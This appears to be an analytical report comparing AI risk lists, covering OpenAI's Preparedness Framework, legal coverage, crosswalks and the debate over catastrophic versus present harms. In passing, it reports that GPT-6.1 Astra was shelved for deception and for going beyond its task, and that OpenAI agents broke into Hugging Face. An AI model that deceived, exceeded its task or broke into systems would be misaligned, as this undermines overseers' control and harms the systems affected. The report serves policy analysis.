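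### OpenAI's framework against 24 risks

A company's own list should affect its work more directly than an outsider's. In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) compared the framework with the MIT repository's 24 subdomains. Using a method from the study of how objects shape what people do, they graded the framework's provisions by strength. The scale runs from allowing an action, through encouraging or requesting it, to demanding it in a way nobody can work around.

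| What the framework does | Subdomains |
|---|---|
| Requests some evaluation | Weapons and cyberattacks; dangerous capabilities; governance failure |
| Requests some research | Competitive dynamics; AI systems pursuing their own goals; lack of capability or robustness |
| Only allows evaluation | The other 18, including privacy, false information and power centralization |

Even this table overstates how much of each category OpenAI's framework covers. Governance failure is in the top row because the framework includes the risk that self-improving AI could outpace OpenAI's oversight, which is a small part of the MIT category. Competitive dynamics is in the second row because of a clause that lets OpenAI relax its safeguards when a rival releases a dangerous model. OpenAI has to check what its rivals have done to use that clause, but few people would call this research into the dangers of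 racing. Within weapons and cyberattacks, the framework doesn't call for any tests for lethal autonomous weapons or high-yield explosives.

Of the five risks that the expert panel rated most severe, the framework calls for some evaluation of two, some research on a third, and nothing on power centralization or false information. It came out several months before the survey began, so OpenAI couldn't have taken the panel's ratings into account. The mismatch mostly reflects OpenAI's five criteria. Coggins and colleagues object to three of them, arguing that a capability can enable severe harm even if it isn't measurable, isn't new, or has effects that are neither sudden nor irremediable.

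OpenAI tested two models it released in 2025, o3 and o4-mini, for bias, false statements, deception and other problems that its framework doesn't track. But those tests have no thresholds that can delay a release.

The study's main finding, that the framework requires nothing, is less informative than it sounds, because almost any voluntary policy would fail the test behind it. Coggins and colleagues reason that the framework is only a PDF file and that OpenAI's leadership can bypass it. Their claim that the framework "encourages" releasing models with medium capabilities is also a stretch, because it rests on OpenAI's decision to stop using the word "medium". OpenAI explained that the lower levels had played no operational part in its work.

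The findings about who decides are stronger. The chief executive, or someone they name, can decide without the Safety Advisory Group's participation, although a board committee can reverse the decision. Coggins and colleagues doubt that committee's independence, citing a May 2024 announcement that named Sam Altman, the chief executive, as one of its leaders. Altman left the committee that September. The framework still leaves much to the judgement of a few people, so outsiders have to look at what those people have done.

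### Two decisions about Astra

OpenAI disclosed in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that Astra might have Critical hacking abilities. Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) that the company would slow the model's development until it had the right safeguards, as the framework required. This is good evidence that a list can change a company's behaviour, because OpenAI had listed the danger in advance, tested for it, got a worrying result and accepted a delay. But OpenAI gave the Hugging Face incident as a reason for slowing down along with the test results, so some of the delay would probably have happened without the framework.

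The second decision is harder to trace to the framework. On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The problem was alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model was more prone to deception than earlier ones and more likely to go beyond what it was supposed to do in pursuit of a task (Jackson, 2026, *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*).

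None of the framework's three tracked categories covers this, because all three concern a model's abilities and deception in this sense is a tendency. The framework addresses misalignment indirectly, through the safeguards that a capable model needs. OpenAI requires safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use of a model with High hacking abilities. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an analysis from when the framework came out, points out that cybersecurity is the only category that triggers these safeguards.

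GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level for hacking, so GPT-6.1 Astra presumably had too. In that case OpenAI needed to show that the model was unlikely to cause severe harm on its own initiative. The framework suggests five claims that a company could use in making that case:

- the model can't carry out the harmful task by itself
- it applies human values reliably and shows very few signs of deception or scheming
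- it understands and follows instructions that rule out the harm
- people and other AI systems monitor it well enough to stop the harm
- it has no access to the systems it would need

Jain's account of the test results undermines the second and third claims, but not the fourth and fifth. The main text of the framework also sets no minimum alignment score for release, so OpenAI could have argued that good monitoring made up for a less trustworthy model. The framework therefore gave OpenAI a reason to worry about the results and the power to act on them, but it didn't clearly call for the decision.

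OpenAI was probably applying newer standards. When it promised in August to revise the framework, it said it now required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* mentions a "blocking alignment evaluation process before internal use", which suggests that a model could fail on alignment alone. But on the day the news about GPT-6.1 came out, OpenAI wrote that it was still working on a framework to codify its new training practices. The standard the model failed to meet may have been quite definite inside the company, but outsiders had no published version to consult.

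The decisions are almost the reverse of what the list of tracked categories would suggest. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which had crossed the highest threshold in a tracked category, because it judged the safeguards sufficient, but it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra over a problem that isn't a tracked category. A sensible explanation is that a model that exceeds its instructions is far more dangerous if it is also an expert hacker. But a list that scores each ability separately doesn't show how two risks combine.

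Jackson gives OpenAI credit for the decision but argues that a private company shouldn't make it. That objection has some merit even for people who think the decision was right. When a company uses an unpublished standard to decide whether to shelve or release a model, outsiders can't tell whether the standard has changed.

### Which risks laws and policies cover

Comparing rules with rankings requires knowing which risks the rules address. The MIT AI Risk Initiative has worked this out for more than 1,000 laws, standards and other documents from AGORA, the archive that Georgetown's CSET maintains. According to *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026), which builds on the results, the project scored each document from one to three on its coverage of each of the 24 subdomains and each of 14 sectors of the economy. Good coverage requires clear and specific references,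 with at least several sentences of description.

The documents cover privacy relatively well and power centralization relatively poorly. Power centralization is where their coverage differs most clearly from the expert panel's ranking, since the panel rated it almost as severe as the three risks that tied for first.

This gap looks somewhat larger in the archive than it is, because AGORA includes only documents that deal directly and substantively with AI and typically leaves out general laws that also apply to it. Competition law can block a merger between two AI companies without mentioning AI. Employment and environmental laws may also cover some of the harms that get little attention in AI-specific documents. A low score therefore doesn't show that a risk is unregulated.

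The scores also measure how much documents discuss a risk, not their legal force. AGORA contains proposed laws as well as enacted ones, so a bill that spends ten paragraphs on privacy but never passes would score higher than an enacted one-line ban on some use of AI. Only the ban would change what companies may do. A count of enacted duties, weighted by how many companies they bind, could therefore rank the risks differently.

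The scores also cannot show that any ranking influenced the rules. Legislators had written most of the documents before the expert panel reported, and the privacy provisions in many AI laws derive from even older data protection rules. To look for influence, the MIT team could score new documents each year and see whether coverage of power centralization rises after a prominent ranking puts it near the top. The team could also check which rankings the new documents cite.

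*From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026) makes the reverse comparison, checking taxonomies against the law. It extracts the sources of risk implied by the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems and uses them as a benchmark for how complete existing taxonomies are. This is helpful to a company that has to comply with the Act. It is limited as a way of judging taxonomies in general, because a taxonomy would be marked down only for omitting sources of risk that legislators noticed, not for omitting ones they missed.

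### Whether extinction warnings crowd out other worries

Critics of existential-risk campaigns often say that talk of extinction distracts from harms that are already happening, such as bias and lost jobs. If they are right, putting extinction at the top of a list draws attention away from those harms, an effect that is not reflected in the ranking.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate effects on society or stressed its benefits, and then said how concerned they were about various risks. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but not less worried about immediate harms. Every group was more concerned about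 immediate harms than about catastrophe.

This is good evidence against the simplest version of the distraction claim. The sample is large, and the study assigned headlines at random, so prior opinions can't easily explain the result. In the University of Zurich's announcement, Hoes concluded that discussion of long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of attention to present ones.

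In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and also found that they respond more to harms close to home. The paper argues that concern rises when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health, whereas warnings of extinction haven't produced sustained public pressure. A campaigner who accepts this might lead with unemployment even if they believe engineered pandemics are worse. How often the public hears about a risk would then be a poor guide to how highly even the campaigners rank it.

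The essay *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* makes a stronger claim, citing the experiments as showing that existential risks don't distract from immediate harms. That seems right for concern, because a person can become more worried about two things at once. But spending more on one risk can leave less money for another. Suppose a research funder has £10 million and spends £5 million on bias and £5 million on weapons. If alarming headlines make the public more worried about both but the budget stays the same, any extra money for weapons must come from bias. If the alarm persuades the government to double the fund, both can gain.

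The experiments don't distinguish between these cases, because nobody in them had money or staff to allocate. They also measured reactions to a few headlines, while officials hear the same warnings for years and meet the people who make them. An institution can drop a subject that the public still cares about, as happened when the British government had its AI institute concentrate on security and not on bias. Extinction warnings may not have caused this, since ministers cited national security and economic growth. Better evidence would come from comparing how grant records and committee timetables changed after a prominent warning with how they changed in countries where the warning got little coverage.

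### Which links have evidence

| Possible influence | Best evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The EU Code's named risks on OpenAI's list | OpenAI restored manipulation after the Code named it | Shown |
| OpenAI's hacking threshold on its development work | The slowdown of August 2026, which OpenAI tied to its framework | Shown, though an incident also contributed |
| Government and company lists on the content of tests | *AIR-Bench 2024* | Shown for being listed, not for rank |
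| OpenAI's written framework on the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | The framework allowed the decision but didn't clearly require it | Not established |
| OWASP's order on security work | Tools and researchers use the categories | Assumed |
| Experts' severity ratings on laws | Most of the laws and policies came first | Assumed |
| Extinction warnings on concern about present harms | Three experiments found no reduction | Tested and not found |
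| Extinction warnings on budgets for present harms | No direct test | Assumed |

In the three cases where the influence is clear, it came from listing a risk or setting a threshold for it, not from ranking one risk above another. A publisher that wants a risk to get more attention may therefore achieve more by stating what should happen when a test goes badly than by moving the risk from third place to first.

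## Comparing two lists that disagree

A reader whose two lists put different risks first doesn't always have to choose between them. Five questions help to show whether the lists contradict each other:

1. Do they rank the same kind of thing?
2. Do they count the same people's losses?
3. Do they look equally far ahead?
4. Do they rest on the same kind of evidence?
5. Do they serve the same decision?

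If any answer is no, both lists may be right. For example, AI came second in Allianz's survey and 30th in the World Economic Forum's two-year ranking. These results don't contradict each other, because Allianz's survey was mostly about companies' own losses, while the Forum ranked risks by harm to the world.

If every answer is yes and the gap is larger than the margin of error, the disagreement is real. A no tells the reader what to correct for. If two surveys differ only in how far ahead they look, for example, the reader can look for results that cover the same period. A no doesn't show that either list is good, since a careless list can also differ in kind from a careful one.

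### Prompt injection and biological weapons

SC Media reports that prompt injection ranks first on OWASP's list for language model applications. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework doesn't track prompt injection, but it does track biological weapons, which aren't on OWASP's list.

| Question | OWASP's list | OpenAI's framework |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of thing | Flaws in an application | Abilities of a model |
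| Whose losses | Mostly those of the organization running the application, and its users | The public's |
| How far ahead | Applications that people are building or running now | Disasters that a new model might make possible, including ones that have never happened |
| Evidence | A vote and recorded incidents | Threat models and tests of models |
| Decision | What developers should repair | Whether OpenAI may release a model |

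All five answers are no, so the lists don't conflict. The hospital's developers can stop their agent from emailing strangers, and the hospital, not OpenAI, decides which files the agent may open. The developers can't stop a novice elsewhere from asking the same model how to culture a virus, but OpenAI can make the model refuse.

The lists would conflict if someone used both for one decision. Suppose a government has one grant for either defences against prompt injection or the screening of DNA orders. It could not use either list to choose, because neither includes estimates of the expected harm from both risks.

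### False information and manipulation

False information and manipulation are a harder case because many lists include one or the other, some ranking it as high as second, while other lists include neither. In the World Economic Forum's survey, misinformation and disinformation ranked fifth for 2026, second over the next two years and fourth over the next ten, according to Arab News' *Geoeconomic confrontation tops global risks in 2026*.

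| List and what its entry covers | Place | Criterion | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Economic Forum: misinformation and disinformation, with or without AI | 2nd of 33 over two years | Likely impact on the world | Respondents' average score |
| Expert panel of Saeri and colleagues: false or misleading information | 5th of 24 | Mean severity by late 2030 | Experts' ratings, including a 12.8% chance of catastrophe |
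| OWASP: a model's own errors | 7th of 10 | Vote (75%) and incidents (25%) | Many incidents but little support in the vote |
| NIST's 2024 profile: information integrity | 8th of 12 | Alphabetical order | None for the place; NIST listed risks for which it had evidence |
| EU Code: harmful manipulation | One of four named risks | Mandatory for every signatory | It can distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations |
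| Google DeepMind's framework: harmful manipulation | Has a threshold | Severe harm through misuse | Models could systematically change beliefs and behaviour |
| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework: harmful manipulation | Named, without tiers | Legal duties | OpenAI calls its approach exploratory |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework: persuasion | Removed in April 2025 | Five conditions | It doesn't fit the criteria and needs society-wide solutions |

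Many of the differences are only apparent, because the entries cover different things. OWASP's entry covers mistakes, such as a legal brief that cites invented cases, while the Code's covers influence. A model that never made a factual error could still manipulate people by choosing which true things to tell them. The entries were also ranked against different risks. The Forum's respondents compared misinformation with wars and floods, while the panel compared false information only with other AI risks.

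The panel's own results depend on how the risk is labeled. The panel rated false information, large-scale disinformation and the pollution of the information ecosystem separately. Only false information made the top five by severity, but the other two made the top five by concern. The same study could therefore support either answer to whether AI experts consider "disinformation" a top risk. The severity ratings also came from different groups of experts. According to Saeri and colleagues, 71 rated false information and 112 rated the pollution of the information ecosystem.

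The Forum's survey used the same respondents and scale for both time horizons, so the change in horizon explains why misinformation falls from second to fourth. It could drop two places because other risks grew, so the fall doesn't necessarily mean respondents expect misinformation to do less harm later. The eighth place in NIST's list reflects only alphabetical order. OpenAI's two documents differ because one is for legal compliance and the other is for release decisions.

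In one of the two remaining disagreements, Google DeepMind thinks a threshold for manipulation is useful for deciding whether a release is safe, and OpenAI, in its Preparedness Framework, doesn't. Both companies use threat models and tests to judge what models can do and how they could harm the public over roughly the same period. They seem to differ over how closely a test must track severe harm before its result can delay a release.

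Part of that dispute is about how persuasive models can become. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the forecast AI 2027, replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that it sees no reason why the limit should be at the level of the best humans. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, lists the persuasion prediction among those that have proved false or soon will. Even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right, Google DeepMind's threshold could be useful, because a model no more persuasive than a good campaigner could talk to millions of people at once.

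In the other disagreement, the White House cited free speech when it told NIST to remove references to misinformation from its framework. The five questions can't resolve this because the objection isn't about the size of the harm. Someone could believe that false information does enormous damage and still not want a government to decide what is false.

### What crosswalks find

A crosswalk is a table that matches the entries of one list with those of another. *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024) is a large crosswalk and the source of AIR-Bench's 314 risks in 45 groups. Its researchers read policies from governments and AI companies line by line and merged passages that described the same risk in different words. They did not use language models, which might have invented entries.

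| Comparison | Groups, out of 45 |
|---|---|
| In every company's policies | 4 |
| In EU policies | 23 |
| In US policies | 20 |
| In Chinese policies | 23 |
| In all three jurisdictions | 7 (though the text names 10) |
| With mandatory requirements under the EU AI Act | 7 |

The four groups that every company covered were privacy violations, types of sensitive data, harassment, and other criminal activity. The first two are about privacy. The US policy covered the disempowerment of workers, but no company's policy did.

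Companies can agree on a heading but disagree about its contents. The harassment group contains 11 specific behaviours, such as bullying and publishing someone's private details, and no company covered more than six of them. The number of risks listed under a subject can also be misleading. The researchers created 72 privacy risks by pairing each kind of violation with each kind of data, and 60 discrimination risks in a similar way. Those two subjects therefore make up 42% of the 314 risks, which reflects the method more than the subjects' importance.

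The study looked for uses that companies forbid, so it left out policies such as the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's framework for releasing models. This matters for manipulation because OpenAI's 2024 usage policies had fuller language on political manipulation than the 2023 version, but a year later the company removed persuasion from the framework. The usage policies alone would suggest that OpenAI had become more concerned about manipulation, and the framework alone would suggest the reverse. Both changes fit OpenAI's decision to handle persuasion partly through usage rules.

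The figures are out of date. They are from June 2024, before the AI Act took effect and the EU's Code existed. The US policy was an executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

A newer crosswalk, *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026), compares the AI Act, NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. It warns that a match can be wrong without anyone noticing when two documents differ in legal force, whom they govern or what they mean by risk. For example, a company might match NIST's advice on bias with the AI Act's rules for hiring software and assume that following the advice satisfies the law. The crosswalk therefore keeps the three documents' risk assessments separate, which seems wiser than averaging them.

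*Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (2026) compares its 15 categories of workplace risk from AI agents with ten established classifications and finds gaps in the established ones. The average similarity of its own categories to one another was 0.01 in vocabulary and 0.24 in meaning, on a scale where one means identical. Someone comparing two lists could use the same measures to find entries that share few words but mean nearly the same thing, then check those pairs by hand.

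### Extreme harms and present ones

Two lists sometimes measure the same things for the same decision and still rank different risks first. The disagreement is then often about whether rare, extreme harms should rank above frequent ones that are already happening.

Narayanan and Kapoor make a prominent case for ranking present harms first. They expect AI to spread over decades, as electricity did, while people and organizations stay in control of it. If so, they argue, harms such as job losses, entrenched discrimination, concentration of power and a polluted information ecosystem are "far more important" than catastrophic ones. These harms can occur without a breakthrough or a rogue system, because they come from people using AI to advance their own interests.

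Narayanan and Kapoor also distrust rankings by expected loss. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car accident from past accidents, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the deck. An AI catastrophe has no comparable record or exact model, so forecasters' estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk "speculative" if it might be zero and research could show this. They put disasters caused by misaligned AI in this class, but treat nuclear war as a real risk whose outcome is unpredictable.

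The AI Futures Project replies that this distinction doesn't hold up. Forecasters disagree about nuclear war too, and two groups of skilled forecasters differed by a factor of ten on the yearly risk of dying in one. The group also compares AI with COVID-19 in early March 2020, when some people dismissed a global pandemic because it depended on unproven assumptions. Waiting for proof was a mistake, because the virus was already spreading fast and travel and trade were constant. The group acknowledges that COVID-19 is a hand-picked example and that many other scares came to nothing. Its main point, which doesn't depend on the example, is that being very unsure whether something is safe is a bad reason to act as if it is.

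Suppose present harms do 100 units of damage a year, and a catastrophe would do 100,000. The catastrophe ranks first if its yearly chance is above 0.1%. A forecaster who thinks the true chance is equally likely to be zero or 1% should use the average, 0.5%, which gives an expected damage of 500 units a year. Leaving the catastrophe off the list because it might be impossible means treating its chance as zero.

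Narayanan and Kapoor's best reply is that the remedies also have uncertain effects, and some could make matters worse. Restricting powerful models to a few companies might help contain a superintelligent system, but it would also concentrate power and leave many products dependent on the same few models. In the example, suppose the restriction halves the chance of catastrophe, which prevents 250 units of harm, but adds 300 units of other harm. The restriction would then be a bad policy even though the catastrophe ranks first. Better defences for hospitals and power grids might prevent only 50 units, but without adding other harm.

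The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, develops this argument. It says that freely downloadable models are only months behind the best ones, so restrictions gain little time. Screening DNA orders and paying people to report software flaws would help whichever model an attacker used, or even if the attacker used none.

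This is a strong argument about which work to fund, but it doesn't show that the catastrophe is the smaller risk. A reader could accept all of it and fund hospitals' defences while still ranking the catastrophe as the larger risk.

The AI Futures Project responds that ordinary security measures suit AI systems that are roughly as capable as people. It expects AI to automate AI research within two to ten years and then to become far more capable than the people defending against it. If that happens, these measures may fail, and it becomes essential that the systems don't aim to cause harm.

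Much of the dispute therefore depends on a forecast. Thompson argues in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) that the most urgent disputes about AI policy are about whether AI is normal. A joint statement by the two camps in November 2025, Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, largely supports this. They agreed that AI is a normal technology until "strong AGI", meaning systems that can do virtually everything the best people can, but faster and more cheaply, and that it would not be normal if strong AGI arrived within a decade. Three AI 2027 authors gave median dates between 2030 and 2035, while Narayanan and Kapoor expected people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years.

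If the catastrophe in the example has a 1% yearly chance when strong AGI exists and zero when it doesn't, it ranks first whenever the chance of strong AGI is above 10%. Someone fairly confident that AI will stay normal could therefore still have to rank the catastrophe first. A smaller estimate of the danger from strong AGI would raise that threshold, so a publisher should state both this estimate and the chance it assigns to strong AGI.

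Narayanan and Kapoor partly changed their view after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026), they wrote that they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions and had underestimated how quickly AI's hacking abilities could improve. They now call AI-driven cyberattacks an urgent risk, but they still prefer to deal with specific dangers one at a time. They also point out that the rogue agents attracted wide attention while still far from causing serious harm. That is some evidence that society will get warnings, but it is weaker evidence about later systems, because these agents were bad at hiding what they did and more capable ones may be better at it.

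Agreeing on a forecast wouldn't settle who has to prove what. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a liberal state shouldn't limit people's freedom based on beliefs that reasonable people can reject. The obvious reply is that this principle lets people who are wrong about a danger block protection for everyone else. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is stronger against a ban on downloadable models, which would affect thousands of harmless users, than against screening DNA orders, which would inconvenience very few.
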